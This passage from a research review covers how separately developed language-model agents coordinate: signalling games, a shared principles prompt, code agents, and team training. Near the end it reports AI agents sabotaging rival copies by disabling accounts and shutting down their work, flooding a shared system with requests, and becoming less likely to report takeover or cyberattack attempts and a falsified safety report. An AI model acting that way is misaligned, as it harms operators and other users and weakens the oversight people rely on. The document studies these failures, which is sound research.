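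Hayler and colleagues also prompted each model 100 times from the same position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Alice's action is then easy to predict, but her signal carries no information, so Bob can do no better than bail out for half a point. This may be because a text agent sees only one animal and never has to decide what it would do if it saw the other. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best plan for playing with strangers. They removed the wall as Alice, and bailed out as Bob if they saw only a signal.

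### Small changes in wording

The next experiments changed the description but not the payoffs. When "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. With a German translation, Qwen3-14B bailed out even more. Other-play treats relabelled versions of a situation alike, but here the labels affected whether Alice signalled. An agent's behaviour under one description is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

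The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself. A model with a consistent convention for what the light means could now use it and earn 10 every time. But GPT-5.2, which had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, now removed it only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal. When Alice saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall in about half of the trials, down from over 95 per cent. Correct information about the partner made these agents perform worse, because they acted as though they had a consistent convention when they didn't.

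Newer models gave mixed results. The table shows how often they removed the wall at three settings for the amount of reasoning before an answer:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but it lowered the average score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from 3.23 to 0.86. Hayler and colleagues report that more reasoning also tended to lower Grok 4.1 Fast's scores, but those scores (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41, each with a standard error of about 1) show no clear trend.

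### A shared set of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a coordination-friendly definition (CFD), a short text of general principles to include in every agent's prompt. In the version they wrote by hand, they instruct each agent to avoid any signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one, and any division of roles that could be reversed. This resembles Treutlein and colleagues' proposal that developers share high-level ideas but not code.

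In the repeat of Cat and Dog, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 because of the CFD. Hayler and colleagues also gave the agents worked examples from three other tasks. Pairs from different companies then averaged 4.8, but individual pairs' averages ranged from −1 to 7, so some pairs were still failing. Each pair played only five games.

Two text agents also played all nine tasks with copies of themselves. The table shows how often they failed, meaning that their score was at or below a limit set for each task:

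| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with CFD | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ad-hoc conventions, hidden signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
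| Matrix game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Without the CFD, both models fail at rates that Hayler and colleagues consider high in seven of the nine tasks. Their standard is strict because they expect almost no failures in tasks this simple.

The CFD made some agents too cautious. In ad-hoc conventions, always revealing the answer earns 50 over ten rounds, while a pair with a working signal can earn up to 100. The CFD led both models to reveal the answer every time. This removed Grok's failures, which had occurred in only 4 per cent of games, but lowered its average from 95.8 to 50. An agent trained for the worst case similarly earns less than it could when its partner is willing to cooperate.

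The failure rate alone is misleading in Brittle Bridge. Grok failed twice as often with the CFD, but its average score rose from about −150 to −16. A collapse loses 1,000 points, so a single one in the 50 games with the CFD would have put the average below −20. The CFD had replaced occasional collapses with long waits in which each agent left the other to go first.

Hayler and colleagues also used a language model to search for better principles. The model proposed changes to a CFD, tested them on programs written for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and kept the versions that improved cross-play. The resulting CFD was about two-thirds shorter and included an instruction to avoid actions that are "good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale". It improved Grok's results as a text agent more than the handwritten version did. Neither version raised scores in a small form of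 Hanabi, where text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that high-entropy training achieves.

### Agents that write programs

Code agents are closer to the teams in earlier experiments, because each one produces a complete joint policy. Hayler and colleagues could therefore pair one program's Alice with another program's Bob. These are the averages for programs by five models:

| Task | Own program | Another program by the same model | Program by a different model | Program by a different model, with CFD |
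|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Ad-hoc conventions, hidden signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 | −93.4 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Matrix game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
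| Permuted levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

In Cat and Dog, the programs nearly always worked with their own other half, as jointly trained agents do, and failed with other programs. Some models' programs shared a convention specific to that model. Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged 10 with one another and −1.63 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −7.5 even with one another, although this figure comes from only three pairs.

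Many programs chose a convention by alphabetical order. This should pair cat with off, because "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but some models treated "on" as the first option and paired cat with on. Others paired cat with off because they treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0. In German, the animals would be in the opposite order, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

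Alphabetical order worked well in the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi. Almost every program linked action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, so programs by different models averaged 9.53. Methods such as other-play, which ignore names, would get the safe score of 8. The CFD lowered the programs' average to 7.10, probably because it discourages the kind of arbitrary convention that had worked. The original version has a unique best policy, which should have made coordination easy. That policy links A with card 2, but some programs still used alphabetical order, and the average was only 6.48.

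Another test offered a lever worth 1.01 and a slightly less valuable one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the best joint policy in both this game and a similar one. Names and pictures can therefore help unfamiliar agents coordinate, but they also add a second sensible plan, so the agents have to agree on which one to follow.

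Reading the rules also has advantages over learning by trial and error. In one game, Alice can see whether Bob's lever will release a trampoline or a tiger, and jumping earns a reward only if Bob pulls the lever and it releases a trampoline. If Bob never pulls, Alice's best policy is never to jump, and if she never jumps, he has no reason to pull. MAPPO and QMIX usually settle on never pulling and never jumping because they improve each agent's behaviour separately. Several language models avoided this by considering a change to both policies at once.

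### Groups of copies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested larger groups on longer tasks. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's model Claude, so the results do not show how Claude works with other companies' agents.

Copies of a model often did the same thing. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name. When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. In a third experiment, agents sharing a limited system each flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

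These results seem to conflict with Cat and Dog, where copies often misunderstood each other. In Anthropic's examples, the agents were in the same situation, so similar choices were likely. Alice and Bob have different roles and see different things, so they can share a model without agreeing on what a signal means. Even when copies make similar choices, this helps only if the task requires matching choices.

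Working in a group helped when the task divided easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Separate agents with assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas the separate agents had searched. Within the areas the separate agents had searched, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than either alone.

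Coordination was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one agent in charge, made little difference, and all the games were poor.

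Another experiment tested whether groups use information that only one member has. Four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. With Mythos 5, a majority of the group voted for the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, but with the other models this happened in only 17 to 36 per cent. Random voting would produce a correct majority 31 per cent of the time. These agents could have shared everything they knew, unlike agents that cannot communicate.

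Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of 120 runs in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Mythos agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. The three agents had no shared reward, so this was not a Dec-POMDP. An operator could create the same conflict by accident, and agents that usually reach a truce may still do damage first.

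### Training language models as a team

Some developers now train language models to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a small organisation. One copy of the model is the chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with different instructions. The agents share files and a message board, and can read records of one another's work. Training rewards every agent equally for the organisation's result, without estimating what each contributed.

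After training in 147 environments, an organisation with up to eight specialists scored 39.0 per cent on a test of mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 per cent for a single agent. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16, but it did not help with coding. Much of the gain came from producing more output, since a single agent given the same number of output tokens recovered about four-fifths of it, though the researchers estimate that this took about three times as long. For two models without this training, working as an organisation lowered scores on 12 of the 16 tests, which suggests that the ability to cooperate came partly from training together.

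These comparisons test teams of copies, so they don't measure how the trained model would work with another company's agent. A different approach, which Zarov and colleagues attribute to the developers of Kimi K2.5, trains only the lead agent and keeps its assistants fixed. This makes the assistants' behaviour more stable during training, but it doesn't by itself prepare the lead agent for assistants that behave differently.

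In their work on strategic risk aversion, Qu and colleagues tested agents with partners they had not met before. The tasks included a collaboration task for language models, and they report that risk-averse training led to reliable cooperation with these partners. This is evidence that the method works on the tasks they tried, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation with every partner.

Training for a team's result can also change behaviour that the reward does not cover. Zarov and colleagues placed agents in scenarios where others attempted a takeover or a cyberattack. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part, but they became less likely to report the problem to people. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though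 their experiments don't establish the cause.

### Which earlier results carry over

Whether an earlier theorem applies depends on its assumptions about the agents:

| Earlier result | Status for language-model agents | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete | Holds by proof | It concerns the task, whatever chooses the actions |
| No learning method succeeds with every open-ended partner | Holds by proof | It covers any learning algorithm, but only in the worst case |
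| A shield enforces a safety rule | Holds by proof | The shield must control every relevant action, and its model must include everything that could happen |
| Tests put a lower limit on a fixed team's average return | Holds by proof | The models, prompts, tools and mix of tasks must stay the same |
| Other-play is best for strangers | Does not hold in general | Language models may share meaningful names |
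| HATRPO, ACPO and high-entropy training converge | Not proved | The theorems assume full observation, tables or both |
| High self-play scores can hide poor cross-play | Holds by analogy | Hayler and colleagues found the same pattern, with a different cause |
| Caution loses reward with a willing partner | Holds by analogy | The CFD had this effect in ad-hoc conventions |

The other-play result does not hold for language-model agents because it assumes that developers share no labels. Programs written by different models beat the safe option in symmetrical Tiny Hanabi because they could all read the same names. In Cat and Dog, the same kind of information led them to incompatible conventions. The theorem therefore no longer limits what separately developed agents can achieve together, but no other theorem guarantees that they will agree.

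The condition for testing is hard to meet when a company runs its agents on someone else's model. When Hayler and colleagues repeated Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast had been deprecated, so they had to use Grok 4.5. They also note that most leading models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If the model runs on another company's servers, the operator usually has no copy of the network to calculate its next action from.

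In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, a shield that stopped agents from changing accounts would have prevented that form of sabotage. But an agent that can write and run its own programs has many more ways to cause harm than a robot on a grid, so a complete model of its possible actions would be much harder to build.

Hayler and colleagues leave combining methods such as other-play and off-belief learning with reinforcement learning for language models to future work. They also leave open how well such agents would adapt to a partner over repeated games, or within a longer task such as Overcooked. Zarov and colleagues' method gives every agent the same credit, so its success does not show whether a centralised critic would help a team of language models.
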